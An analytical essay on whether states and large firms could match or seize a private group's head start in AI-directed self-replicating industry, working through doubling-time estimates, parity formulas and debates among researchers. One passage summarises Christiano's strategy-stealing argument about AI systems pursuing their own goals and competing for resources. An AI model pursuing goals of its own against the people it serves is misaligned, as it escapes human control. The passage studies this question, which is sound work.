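# How states and large firms could match or take over a private head start in self-replicating industry

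## The head-start worry and the sceptical answer to it

Self-replicating industry is production in which robots, factories and power plants, directed by artificial intelligence (AI), build more of the same. Nobody has it yet. Several researchers expect it to become possible once AI can do the planning, and robots the manual work, that industry now needs people for. Some of them worry about who will own the first working example. If a small private group owned it, the group's holdings could double repeatedly until they produced as much as a major industrial country. Sceptics reply that the group would grow rich but gain no lasting relative power, because states and large firms would adopt the same machines from a far larger base, or would take over its factories.

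### What a private loop is

A private loop is a privately controlled set of robots, factories and energy supply whose output is mainly more of the same. No single machine in it has to be able to copy itself. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, describes factories that can reproduce only collectively, each producing parts for machines that produce parts for other machines. Most of the loop would look like heavy industry. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), an essay in the online publication AI Frontiers, describes a workforce of robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes. People could still do some of the work at first. Binder estimates that if humans had to handle one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more of them.

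The worry comes from compounding. The doubling time is the time a stock of productive capital takes to double by reinvesting its own output. Ten doublings multiply a stock by 1,024, so a loop worth $1 billion that doubled every year would be worth about $1 trillion after ten years. Ordinary firms cannot do this because new factories need workers, and the supply of workers barely grows, so extra factories would stand empty. Binder points out that modern economies consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

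Robot workers remove that limit, so an economy can choose its reinvestment rate, the fraction of output put into new productive capital instead of consumption or other uses. On Binder's figures, an economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output and roughly every 12 if it reinvested everything. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), the longer technical work behind the essay, compares two countries that start out equal, one of which reinvests everything and the other half. After two years, the first has about twice the production of the second. A private group has no population to house or pay pensions to, so it would probably reinvest nearly all its output.

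*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* contains a toy model that comes close to describing a privately funded, self-replicating industry. Each year, a group of investors diverts a share of national output into factories staffed entirely by robots, and those factories reinvest everything they make in their own growth. If the share is 0.1% of GDP, the robot sector matches the output of the whole existing economy after about twelve years. In the United States, that share is about $30 billion a year, a large sum but one that private investors could raise. A sceptic would first object that the model treats the existing economy as roughly static while the robot sector grows.

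Output on that scale would also be a source of military power. Binder argues that military power still depends on industrial capacity, and that an automated economy would need no defence workers to build weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a company at the technological frontier might very rapidly build an automated military from scratch.

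### How fast it could double

Two recent estimates for the period just after full automation, one by Davidson and Hadshar and one by Binder, are both about a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* lists several others that broadly agree, the oldest from 2001. Both recent estimates assume today's physical technology, run by cheap and plentiful AI.

Davidson and Hadshar compare the $2.6 trillion of value that American manufacturing adds each year with the $5.4 trillion of physical capital it uses (they write billions, evidently a slip). Dividing the capital by the annual value added gives a doubling time of about two years. They shorten this to a year or less because superhumanly able managers might get two to four times as much out of the same plant. The division slightly overstates the doubling time, since new machines start work before the doubling is complete. With continuous reinvestment,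 and before any allowance for wear, the same figures give about 1.4 years.

Davidson and Hadshar's second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But a self-replicating industry has to build new factories instead of renting space in old ones, and rushed construction is expensive, so they raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about one year, because AI would replace the human mental work that is now part of a robot's price. All of these adjustments are judgement calls. They call the piece a rough research note, and its estimates are not quite consistent, with about a year in the main text and "a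 few years" at the end of the appendix.

Binder's method is more systematic. He took the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, replaced the workers with robots and computer chips, and computed how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. The method, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, gives a doubling time of roughly a year, or well under two years with construction delays included. In the technical version, which allows for the cost of robots, poorer ores and building times, the doubling time ranges from nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how many hours a week the plants run. The technical version also finds comparable rates for other rich industrial economies. This supports the sceptic, because it suggests that such rapid growth does not depend on any one country's way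 of making things.

The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and the technical series thanks Davidson for comments. Both estimates also assume full automation, so neither helps show whether or when it will happen.

Faster rates may follow. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months using only existing or past production methods, chosen to suit a world where labour costs almost nothing. Factories would have no offices or canteens, and would use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and older processes that need more workers and less machinery. Davidson and Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, think doublings could eventually take days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in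 days and rat populations in about six weeks. These examples show that physical things with brains can multiply that quickly, but whether machines able to make chips and steel could approach such speeds is an open question. A yearly doubling is the better-supported figure for the early years, when a head start would matter.

Factories in late 2026 are far from replicating themselves. People still build and staff the plants that make robots, and most humanoid robots cannot yet do much useful work (Denain and Rivière, 2026, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*). Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, treat robots making robots as a hypothetical process for which there is no production data. They say it would become self-reinforcing only if working robots produced new ones faster than old ones wore out.

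### The sceptical argument

The sceptic's case concerns incumbents, the existing states and large firms that hold nearly all of today's industrial capital.

1. Incumbents can get the same technology as the private loop.
2. They can deploy it as fast.
3. They start from far more capital.
4. So the private group's relative share does not rise.

A party's relative share is its productive capital divided by everyone's, so it can stay flat even while that capital grows enormously. If the group owns P and the incumbents own I, the group's share is P / (P + I), which doesn't change if both double. Davidson makes the same point about countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). An American economy eight times the size of the British one stays eight times the size for as long as both grow at the same exponential rate. Similarly, a group that went from $1 billion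 to $1 trillion while the incumbents also grew a thousandfold would be much richer but have the same share as before.

The conclusion is slightly too strong. The group is first by assumption, so it has a head start, which is the time between the private loop beginning to grow and incumbents beginning to grow by the same means. Its share rises during that time and then levels off at the higher figure. Binder notes that two years' lead in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production. The incumbents' larger base protects them when they are late, because a group that held one ten-thousandth of the total and quadrupled it would still hold only four ten-thousandths. If incumbents adopted the technology on the same day as the group and at the same speed, their size would make no difference, because every share would stay the same.

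The list also depends on incumbents reinvesting about as much as the group does. Voters want houses and hospitals, and a state that put half its new output into consumption would grow more slowly than a group that reinvested everything. Binder guesses that competition would push everyone towards high reinvestment. That is plausible between rival powers, but less obviously true of a state facing a single firm that it does not yet regard as a rival.

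The sceptical answer also depends on incumbents already owning the right sort of capital. Much of what they own is housing, shops, offices and hospitals, which are of little use for making machine tools. According to *Part 2* of the technical series, an automated American economy would need around four years to double its energy output for the first time, because it would first have to rebuild itself around machinery, metals and construction. Tearing down and reusing existing assets would save a few months at most. A private group could build capital in the proportions that allow fast growth from the first day, but it would have to buy its first machines, chips and power from the same suppliers as everyone else, so it would share some of the incumbents' delay.

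### Matching and absorbing

The numbered argument describes only one way incumbents could respond to a private loop, which is to match it by building loops of their own. Matching depends on the incumbents' willingness to invest quickly and on technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users by sale, copying, staff movement or theft.

A state can also absorb the private loop by directing it, seizing it or becoming its owner. This does not depend on any of the four lines above. The state does not have to understand the technology, copy it or grow as fast, as long as the factories stand on territory it controls and it acts before their owners can resist. Factories, mines and power stations are hard to hide and harder to move, which makes them easier for a state to control than software.

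Either rivals catching up or the state taking the factories would be enough to end a private head start, so anyone who thinks it would last must explain why both would fail. People who take that view tend to accept this. Davidson considers it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. In his scenario, the company lobbies hard against intervention by a government that has very strong national security reasons to step in. In a comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader argued that even a small nation could easily do it with a large enough lead, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. A company has less protection than a small nation because it is subject to a government.

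Matching spreads the new industry among many owners, whereas absorbing it keeps it in one piece under whoever controls the state. If that state's rivals have nothing similar, its share of world capital goes up. So the sceptic may be right that a private group would gain no lasting power, but that is no reason to worry less about concentration in general.

### What would count as winning

How hard it is for a company to outgrow everyone else depends on the standard used. Davidson's standard is that the company can produce more than half of global output. He estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, so even a company buying $1 trillion of it a year would remain far short of that threshold, and the rest would have to come from the growth of its self-replicating industry.

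A group might care more about its own country, since a firm that held most of the host state's industry would be hard to govern whatever its share of world industry. *Part 1* counts about $27 trillion of private productive capital in the United States, or $34 trillion with the public roads, water systems and power utilities that industry relies on. Davidson's world figure must use a different measure, because comparing the two would give the United States only about a twelfth of the world's capital, which is unlikely for a country with a quarter of its output. If capital is spread roughly as output is, the world total on *Part 1*'s measure would be closer to $140 trillion, and matching the host state's capital would take about two fewer doublings than matching the world's.

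Military output may be the easiest threshold for a private group to reach. In peacetime most states spend only a few per cent of their output on their militaries, so a group with 3% of a country's productive capital that used all of it to make weapons could, on paper, match the yearly arms production of a state that spent 3%. The state would still have its existing arsenal, perhaps including nuclear weapons, and in an emergency it could spend many times more. The group would also grow more slowly, because drones and shells do not build factories. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill suggest that a state with twice a rival's GDP might have the equivalent of a thirty-year lead in technology, and that this might be enough for military dominance. If they are right, a loop could become dangerous well before it held most of the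 world's capital, and incumbents would have less time to match or absorb it.

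## How long a head start must be when both sides grow at the same rate

The sceptic holds that incumbents can copy whatever a private group does and so keep their lead. This is one case of the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that any route to influence open to one party is open to others of similar size. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set it out in a 2019 essay about a future in which some AI systems work for people and others pursue their own goals. If people and the systems loyal to them held 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-run future, because they could divide into ninety-nine groups that each did whatever the remaining 1% did. The sceptic applies the same reasoning to factories, with a private loop in place of the disloyal systems and incumbents in place of everyone else.

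### The coalition argument

The mathematics behind Christiano's essay comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her game, many players act at the same time and then divide a fixed total, under rules that treat all players alike. Suppose a rival bloc contains 1% of the players. The other 99% can split into ninety-nine groups of the rival's size, and each group can choose its actions in the same way as the rival. The rules favour none of the hundred groups, so each can expect 1% of the total and the majority can expect 99%.

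On Taylor's result, the ninety-nine groups could hold their share without coordinating with one another, as long as each was as well organised internally as the private group and used its capital equally well. That helps the sceptic, because the incumbents are many firms and nearly two hundred states that seldom act together.

In some games a bare majority can get much more than its proportional share. In Taylor's example, only the players who pick the most popular option get anything. A coalition with slightly more than half the players can secretly agree on a randomly chosen option and take nearly everything. So no minority has a strategy that guarantees it a worthwhile share in every game. A private group that relied on other people's ports, power grids and chip factories would be in a similar position if the owners agreed to deal only with each other.

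The result is weaker when the majority does not divide evenly into groups of the rival's size. A reader of *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* pointed out that the majority can even lose in this case. For example, five players each pick red or blue. Those who pick the more popular colour each pay a dollar, and the others share the money. Two players who always pick different colours will beat the other three. This hardly matters when incumbents are hundreds of times larger than the rival, since the leftover fraction is tiny.

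Other conditions are harder to meet in an industrial race. The majority has to know the rival's strategy to copy it, which Taylor calls a major problem because the best action usually depends on circumstances such as a player's location. Plans for a robot factory beside a cheap hydroelectric dam would need many changes before a firm without such a dam could use them. Taylor's players also all move at once, so none has a head start.

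### Where copying breaks down

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption might fail, and several apply to factories. It is easier to build AI systems and institutions that pursue a goal if the goal is easy to check, and many people can coordinate more easily around a simple goal than a complicated one. "More robots by June" is simple and easy to check. States want public health, security and a tolerable distribution of income, and officials can disagree for years about whether policies are achieving these goals.

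Taylor's game also leaves out threats. The total is fixed, so no player can gain by threatening to destroy part of it. Real rivals can threaten sabotage or war, and the side with more to lose may give way. Between a firm and its own government, threats probably favour the government as long as only the government has an army.

Some parties also care less than others about the distant future. Christiano thinks this gives the more patient side a one-time advantage, after which the contest goes on as before. That seems to understate the advantage in an industrial race, where a party that consumes more of its output loses ground every year.

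In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines "locust-like" parties that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, while a party that wanted the galaxy for some other purpose would not. Rivals who want resources for some further end could agree to avoid such a wasteful race, but locusts would refuse because consuming resources as fast as possible is their goal.

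Carlsmith is writing about the very long run, and he admits that locusts are an extreme case, chosen to make the assumption fail. But a group that wanted only more factories for ten years would have a milder form of the same advantage over a state that also wanted hospitals, whatever the group planned to do with the factories afterwards.

### The parity formula

Suppose first that neither side has an advantage of this kind, so that both grow at the same rate once they have started. A private loop begins with capital s, its seed. Incumbents own capital K. The doubling time is T and the head start is L. During the head start the incumbents' stock stays where it is, while the loop doubles L/T times. After that both sides double every T, so the ratio between them stops changing. It settles at:

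private capital / incumbent capital = (s/K) × 2^(L/T)

Parity means a ratio of one, which requires:

L = T × log₂(K/s)

The term log₂(K/s) is the number of doublings that would turn s into K. A seed ten times as large reduces that number by only 3.3, whereas halving the doubling time halves the head start that the group needs.

This table gives the settled ratio for a loop that starts with 0.25% of the incumbents' capital.

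| Head start | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.35% | 1% | 16% |
| 9 months | 0.42% | 2% | 128% |
| 1 year | 0.5% | 4% | over 1,000% |
| 2 years | 1% | 64% | far beyond parity |

With a one-year doubling time, the better-supported figure for the early years, a six-month lead raises the ratio from 0.25% to 0.35%. The sceptic is right that this is close to nothing. With monthly doubling, the same lead would give the group about a seventh of the world's capital.

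The formula slightly understates the head start the private group would need, because it assumes that incumbents don't grow while they wait to automate. If their ordinary economy grew at 3% a year, the required head start would rise from 8.6 years to about 9.0. The formula also counts only what the seed produces, so it overstates the head start needed by a company that could keep buying capital from outside the loop with income from software or medicines.

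### A company with $1 trillion

The hypothetical company in Davidson's Forethought piece on outgrowing the world is a useful test, because he gives it nearly every advantage. It is alone at the frontier of AI, perhaps because it was the first to automate its own research and then bought up most of the world's AI chips. It therefore controls almost all of the world's high-quality mental work, but few of its factories. The company has to own more physical capital than everyone else combined before another company catches up in AI.

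Davidson assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine more months. This is generous, as he says, because acquiring the capital would also use up some of the company's lead in AI. If the capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in that time, more than the $400 trillion held by the rest of the world.

With K/s at 400, the formula gives a head start of log₂(400), or 8.6 doublings. The company therefore needs 8.6 years if capital doubles yearly, or 8.6 months if it doubles monthly. Davidson expects capital to double yearly just after full automation. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to about $1.7 trillion in nine months, so he bet against the company.

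Davidson later became a little less confident. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's piece, a reader asked why he had used the doubling time from so early in the development of AI. He agreed that he should have started from a later point, the end of what he calls the software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software. By then the company would have far better AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots, so its factories might double faster.

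In the scenario Davidson now finds most plausible, a company has a lead of about six months, about $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that double in number about every month. At that constant rate, six doublings would turn $250 billion into $16 trillion, or 4% of the $400 trillion everyone else has. Matching everyone else in six months would take 10.6 doublings, or one every 17 days on average. Davidson assumes that doubling times would keep shortening as the company grew. The section "What changes if growth speeds up with size" covers that possibility. Even so, he would bet against the company on the economics alone.

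Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, disagreed with him in the same comments. He thinks a single company with a large enough lead could outgrow the rest of the world through trade. It would sell software, drugs and entertainment, spend the money on raw materials and labour, and use those to build a robot economy with a short doubling time. He expects that by the time its rivals had made up six months in AI, the leader would already hold more than half of the capital useful for further growth.

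Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about T, the doubling time. For a six-month lead to give parity from a $1 trillion seed, capital would have to double about every three weeks. Davidson thinks it is hard to know whether physical capital would double even every three months so soon after the software explosion. Kokotajlo answered that superintelligent AI might design and build something like self-copying nanotechnology in under three months, and that this might double quickly enough. He put the probability between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%. Nobody has shown that machines able to make steel and chips can double in three weeks, and the best estimates of the doubling time for existing technology are more than ten times as long. The present evidence favors Davidson, but it covers only today's production methods, and Kokotajlo's claim depends on methods that nobody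 has invented yet.

Their disagreement over suppliers also affects how long the head start must be. The leading AI company would grow faster if it could use the machines and knowledge of firms such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking equipment. Davidson thinks ASML could demand a large part of the profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the next AI company instead. Whatever the leader paid ASML would fund incumbents' growth instead of its own. Kokotajlo answers that the leader could buy ASML, steal its data or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubts the theft would work, since such firms keep their secrets on machines with no internet connection and in people's heads, and he thinks that starting again from ASML's suppliers would take many months. That delay could use up a six-month lead.

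### How much the starting figures matter

Davidson gets his rough figure of $400 trillion by multiplying world output of about $100 trillion by a capital-to-output ratio of four. According to *Global Wealth Accumulation and Ownership Patterns, 1800–2025* (2025), a working paper from the World Inequality Lab, the ratio has reached a historic peak of 6–6.5. That would raise the world's stock to $600–650 trillion, which adds only 0.6 to 0.7 of a doubling.

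Narrower measures of capital lower the number of doublings needed. A $1 trillion seed would need 7.1 doublings to match the $140 trillion measure, which mainly counts capital that industry relies on, and 5.1 to match only the $34 trillion in the United States. Weighting capital by its usefulness for growth, as Kokotajlo suggests, could lower the number further, although some of the company's own purchases would presumably count for less too.

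Together, these adjustments change the required head start by about four doublings. Shortening the doubling time from a year to a month divides the required head start by twelve.

The starting size matters more if the private group really is small. Self-replicating industry that began with $1 billion would have to double 18.6 times to reach Davidson's world total. If it doubled every year, it would need a head start of nearly nineteen years, during which no state or large firm adopted the same machines. So if both sides grow at the same rate, a small group is a worry only if doubling is very fast or incumbents are almost unbelievably slow to adopt the machines.

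### When one side reinvests more

Equal growth is a strong assumption even when both sides have identical machines. How fast a stock of capital grows also depends on what its owner does with the output:

growth rate = reinvestment rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose each dollar of capital produces 80 cents of output a year, and 5% of the capital stock wears out each year (depreciation). A private group that reinvests 90% of its output grows at 67% a year, and its capital doubles in just over a year. Incumbents who reinvest 30% grow at 19% a year and take 3.6 years to double. If the group starts with $1 trillion and the incumbents with $400 trillion, the group catches up after about 12.5 years, even without a head start.

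Economists would not normally expect a difference in saving to do this. *Can China Catch Up with Greece* (Higgins 2023) uses the same bookkeeping for an ordinary economy, in which next year's capital is this year's capital, minus wear, plus new investment. In that economy, a high investment rate makes a country richer but does not change its long-run growth rate. Once the ratio of capital to output becomes constant, the country grows only through growth in its workforce and productivity.

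The supply of workers would no longer limit an automated economy. The economist Philip Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that extra capital earns less and less while labour is scarce, which holds back people who save a lot. Under full automation the return stops falling, so people who keep saving a lot pull further and further ahead of everyone else.

Trammell is mainly concerned with inequality between people. He thinks it would settle at a very high level if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved at the same rate and earned the same return, but he expects saving rates and returns to differ. For countries, he expects something closer to the sceptic's flat shares, with relative incomes per person staying roughly proportional to the capital each country started with.

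How long the private group would need depends heavily on how much incumbents reinvest. In this table the group always reinvests 90%.

| Incumbents reinvest | Incumbents' yearly growth | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 9.4 |
| 30% | 19% | 12.5 |
| 50% | 35% | 18.7 |
| 70% | 51% | 37 |
| 90% | 67% | never |

If depreciation is the same for both sides, it doesn't affect the last column, which depends only on the gap in reinvestment and the output per unit of capital.

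A head start adds little to this. If the incumbents in the second row did not grow for two years before they began to automate, the group would reach parity only nine or ten months sooner. Over a decade, higher reinvestment can raise the group's share far more than a head start can, because it raises the share every year instead of once.

It would also be easy to overlook. In that same row, the group's capital would be less than 3% of the incumbents' after five years and about 12% after eight. When the two sides reached parity, the incumbents would be almost eleven times richer than when they began, so most people would have lived through a boom while their collective share fell by half.

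But the group might not manage to reinvest 90%. If the host state taxed a third of the loop's output and the group reinvested 90% of the rest, its effective reinvestment rate would fall to 60%. Against incumbents who reinvested 30%, parity would then take 25 years instead of 12.5. Payments to suppliers such as ASML would have a similar effect. Trammell thinks a highly progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

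Returns on capital could also differ. Trammell points out that the fastest-growing firms are often private, so only their founders, early employees and large investors can own them. If a private loop got more output from each dollar of capital than incumbents did, it would grow faster than they would, even if both reinvested at the same rate.

### Setting aside a larger loop

Incumbents could stay ahead by setting aside a loop larger than the private one and reinvesting as large a share of its output, without making the whole economy reinvest 90%. One per cent of the incumbents' $400 trillion of capital is $4 trillion, four times the private group's seed. If that loop also grew at 67% a year, it would stay four times as large, and the group could never reach parity. The other 99% of the incumbents' capital could go on producing houses, food and medical care.

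The cost looks bearable, since $4 trillion is about 4% of one year's world output on Davidson's figures. Incumbents would also have to give up nearly everything their loop produced, which would be about $3 trillion in the first year and more later. Part of the incumbent economy would have to adopt the private group's priorities, which is what worries Carlsmith, though on a small scale. For example, if the group raised its reinvestment from 90% to 100%, the incumbents would have to do the same in their loop.

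Even if incumbents start with a larger loop, the private group's share of all capital would still rise. The two loops would gradually dwarf the rest of the economy, and the group would own a fifth of the capital in them. If the other 99% of incumbents' capital kept reinvesting 30%, the group's share would rise from 0.25% to about 12% after ten years and then approach 20%. To hold it below 5% in the long run, incumbents would have to start their loop with at least $19 trillion, nearly 5% of their stock. The sceptic can therefore say that the group would never overtake everyone else, but the stronger claim that it would gain no relative power holds only if incumbents reinvest about as much across all their capital as the group does.

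The longer incumbents wait, the larger the share of their capital they must set aside to match the private loop. After a head start of L, that share is (s/K) × 2^(L/T), where s is the private seed, K is the incumbents' capital and T is the doubling time. The same expression gives the settled ratio. With a $1 trillion seed, $400 trillion of incumbent capital and yearly doubling, the share is 0.25% if they start at once, 1% after two years and 8% after five. With monthly doubling, it reaches 16% after six months.

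Matching the head start would be harder for a single state than for the whole world. The United States has $34 trillion of capital, and 1% of that is $340 billion, a third of the seed in Davidson's example. The country would need about 3% of its capital to match the seed on the first day, and about 12% after the seed had doubled yearly for two years. The section "What wartime mobilization shows about a state's speed" covers whether a government could redirect that much industry in time.

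## What changes if growth speeds up with size

So far, we have assumed that each side's growth rate doesn't depend on its size. Under superexponential growth, the rate rises as an economy gets larger, so the larger of two economies grows faster and widens its lead even if both use the same machines and reinvest the same fraction of output. Tom Davidson built his main argument in Forethought's piece on outgrowing the world around this possibility, mostly with countries in mind. Acceleration hurts a small private group if incumbents adopt the machines at the same time, but helps it if they adopt them late enough.

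### Why automation might make growth accelerate

Once AI and robots can do all the work, output can buy labour as well as machines, and that labour produces more output. Davidson argues that this feedback loop, added to those already in the economy, would make growth faster and faster.

The new loop does not make the growth rate rise by itself. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes an economy of robots in which each robot can build a certain number of new ones a year. If that number stays the same, the robots multiply exponentially, at a constant and possibly very fast rate. Growth becomes superexponential only if the technology keeps improving as the economy grows, so that each robot can build more every year. The number of robots might then double in one year and triple in the next.

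Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* why growth might speed up as an economy gets larger. Any number of factories can use the same idea at once, so an economy that doubles its machines and other capital, and spends some of the extra output on research, can more than double its output. New ideas get harder to find, but estimates for the US economy suggest that this would not cancel the effect. On those estimates, growth accelerates as long as doubling capital, with no new ideas, raises output by at least about 60%.

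### How the larger economy pulls away

Davidson illustrates the argument with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate at any moment is k times output, where k measures how strongly size speeds up growth. An economy that is twice as large therefore grows twice as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If output starts at Y₀, it becomes infinite at time 1/(kY₀), which is the economy's time to runaway. No real economy would get that far, but the figure is useful for comparing two parties.

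Suppose two economies have the same k, but one is eight times the size of the other, as the American economy is compared with the British. If the larger one starts by growing at 3% a year, it reaches runaway in 33 years. The smaller one starts at less than 0.4% a year and would take 267 years. After 30 years, the larger economy is about 71 times the size of the smaller.

A lead can also stay the same in years while the gap in output grows. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a leader produces 50% more than a follower, which puts it 14 years ahead at 3% annual growth. If output for both later doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower.

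If incumbents and a private group automated on the same day, the incumbents would do better than the sceptic claims. A group with one four-hundredth of their capital would grow at one four-hundredth of their rate, and its share would shrink towards zero.

### The head start a small group would need

The group's only hope under this equation is to start first. Let capital stand in for output, with s for the group's seed and K for the incumbents' capital, as before. The group reaches runaway at time 1/(ks). Incumbents begin after a head start of L, so they reach it at L + 1/(kK). The group overtakes them only if it gets there first, which requires:

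L > (1 − s/K) × 1/(ks)

The group's own time to runaway is 1/(ks), so its head start must be longer than a fraction 1 − s/K of that time. For Davidson's company with $1 trillion, s/K is 1/400, so this fraction is 99.75%.

To win, the group must therefore already be as large as the incumbents when the incumbents start. Most of the group's growth comes at the very end. After 90% of its time to runaway, it has grown only tenfold. After 99%, it has grown a hundredfold but still owns only a quarter as much as the incumbents, who would win if they started then.

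The result assumes that k is the same for both sides. If a $1 trillion group could double its capital in a year, incumbents with $400 trillion would then double theirs in 22 hours. If the incumbents took a year, the group would take 400 years. Neither is believable, so the equation can't be a good description of two parties whose sizes differ this much.

A group with much better AI might have a higher k. If its k were 100 times the incumbents', it would need a head start of only 75% of its time to runaway, and it could win after growing to 1% of their size. At 400 times, it would need no head start. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether better AI could make up for having so few factories, which nobody has measured.

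Growth may also accelerate less sharply than in Davidson's equation, where each doubling takes half as long as the last. The table shows the head start that a group with 1/400 of the incumbents' capital would need if its first doubling took a year and k were the same for the group and the incumbents.

| Time saved on each successive doubling | Head start needed | Share of the group's time to runaway |
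|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 years | no runaway |
| 10% | 6.0 years | 60% |
| 20% | 4.3 years | 85% |
| 30% | 3.2 years | 95% |
| 50% | 2.0 years | 99.75% |

So acceleration shortens the wait that would put a small group ahead. It also changes the outcome of Davidson's later scenario, in which a company has a six-month lead. If the company's robots keep doubling monthly, it ends with 4% of what everyone else has. If each doubling instead took 13% less time than the last, the company would match everyone else in those six months, and its tenth doubling would take about nine days.

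Falling short would hurt the group more than it would under a constant growth rate, where a party that reaches 4% of the incumbents' capital stays at 4%. Under Davidson's equation, a group that had 4% when the incumbents started would have about 0.13% by the time the incumbents' capital had doubled five times. Even a group that started with 90% would fall to 22% over the same period.

### Davidson's objections to his own argument

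Davidson's equation treats each country as a closed economy, and his first objection is that countries trade. If they do, the size of the trading bloc determines how fast its members grow. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow without trade, the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that the argument holds only for a country or bloc that starts with more than 50% of world output.

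He finds it plausible that a leader in AI could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 70% of the total. The comparison is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries and left it far below half. Passing half would be easier for a bloc, since the United States and its main allies already produce slightly more than that.

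A country below the threshold probably couldn't get above it by bargaining. It would be left behind if talks failed, so it could not demand a larger share. Davidson thinks a natural deal would divide the gains so that shares stayed the same.

Davidson is not convinced by the second objection he considers, that no country can make everything it needs. Chips, for example, pass through many specialised steps in different countries, and a country that suddenly stopped trading would have to recreate the missing ones. Davidson imagines that this cuts everyone's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it could avoid much of the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually. If the economy doubled every year or even every week, the lost output would soon come back.

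But he assumes that the cut would hurt both sides equally. The leader would have to replace everything it used to buy from the rest of the world, and if it lacked one essential step in making chips, its output could fall much further than the rest of the world's.

The objection that worries him most is that followers could copy the leader's technology, which the section "How the technology reaches states and rival firms" covers. The last objection is about precedent. If 51 out of 100 equal parties form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, nothing stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. Parties who expected this might refuse to join.

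Davidson doubts that this would deter them. They might take the risk anyway, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises never to split. He finds two other arguments more compelling. A shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

### Applying them to a company

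A company is in a weaker position than a country in nearly every respect. With $1 trillion of capital, it would own about a quarter of 1% of the world's total, far below the 50% threshold. As long as it traded with everyone else, it would grow along with the whole bloc. If it stopped trading, it would grow only as fast as a very small economy. Growth that speeds up with size would help the company only after some other advantage had brought it close to half of the world's capital.

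A new robot company also could not credibly threaten to stop trading, because it would depend on outsiders for chips, ore, electricity and land, and losing any one of them could stop its growth. The United States, by contrast, could survive a collapse in imports with most of its farms, mines and power stations intact.

The precedent objection also counts against a private loop. Davidson says that a country can ignore the danger of a breakaway because its government would prevent one. A private loop that tried to outgrow everyone would be such a breakaway, and its government could stop it. But Davidson expects a company to be better coordinated than a country, and so more likely to refuse deals that would help others keep up.

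In the comments under his piece, Davidson explained why he thought the company had to pass everyone else in physical capital before they caught up in AI. If the others caught up first, they would still own more capital, so they would build more machines during the next doubling and learn more from building them. That learning would improve their machines, and their capital would double faster from then on. This is the superexponential argument again, with manufacturing experience as the reason size speeds up growth.

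Davidson later decided that this reasoning relied too much on how many machines each side had built. A company with much smarter AI might learn more from each machine. It would also build its factories over several doublings, so it could use the results of each experiment to plan the next, which rivals that built the same amount in a single doubling could not do. He added a note to the piece saying that a company was more likely to succeed than he had thought.

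### A small country with a six-month lead

Daniel Kokotajlo was the reader who argued in those comments that even a small nation could outgrow the world. His reference there to an earlier essay of his own identifies him as the Kokotajlo who wrote *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). As an example, he imagined that Israel had 5% of the world's computing power and a six-month lead in AI, and that it faced no war or trade embargo.

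He acknowledged that the United States would probably catch up quickly, because it would have more than ten times as much computing power as Israel. He therefore asked readers to suppose that Israel had superintelligent AI and that the United States needed six more months to get it, a setup he called unlikely.

Israel would then follow the route he described for a company, selling software and medicines to pay for robot factories, and would produce more than half of the world's useful output before others caught up in AI. It could then stop trading with them. Kokotajlo thinks that if progress ran at about 100 times its normal speed, a six-month lead would be like a 50-year lead in military technology today.

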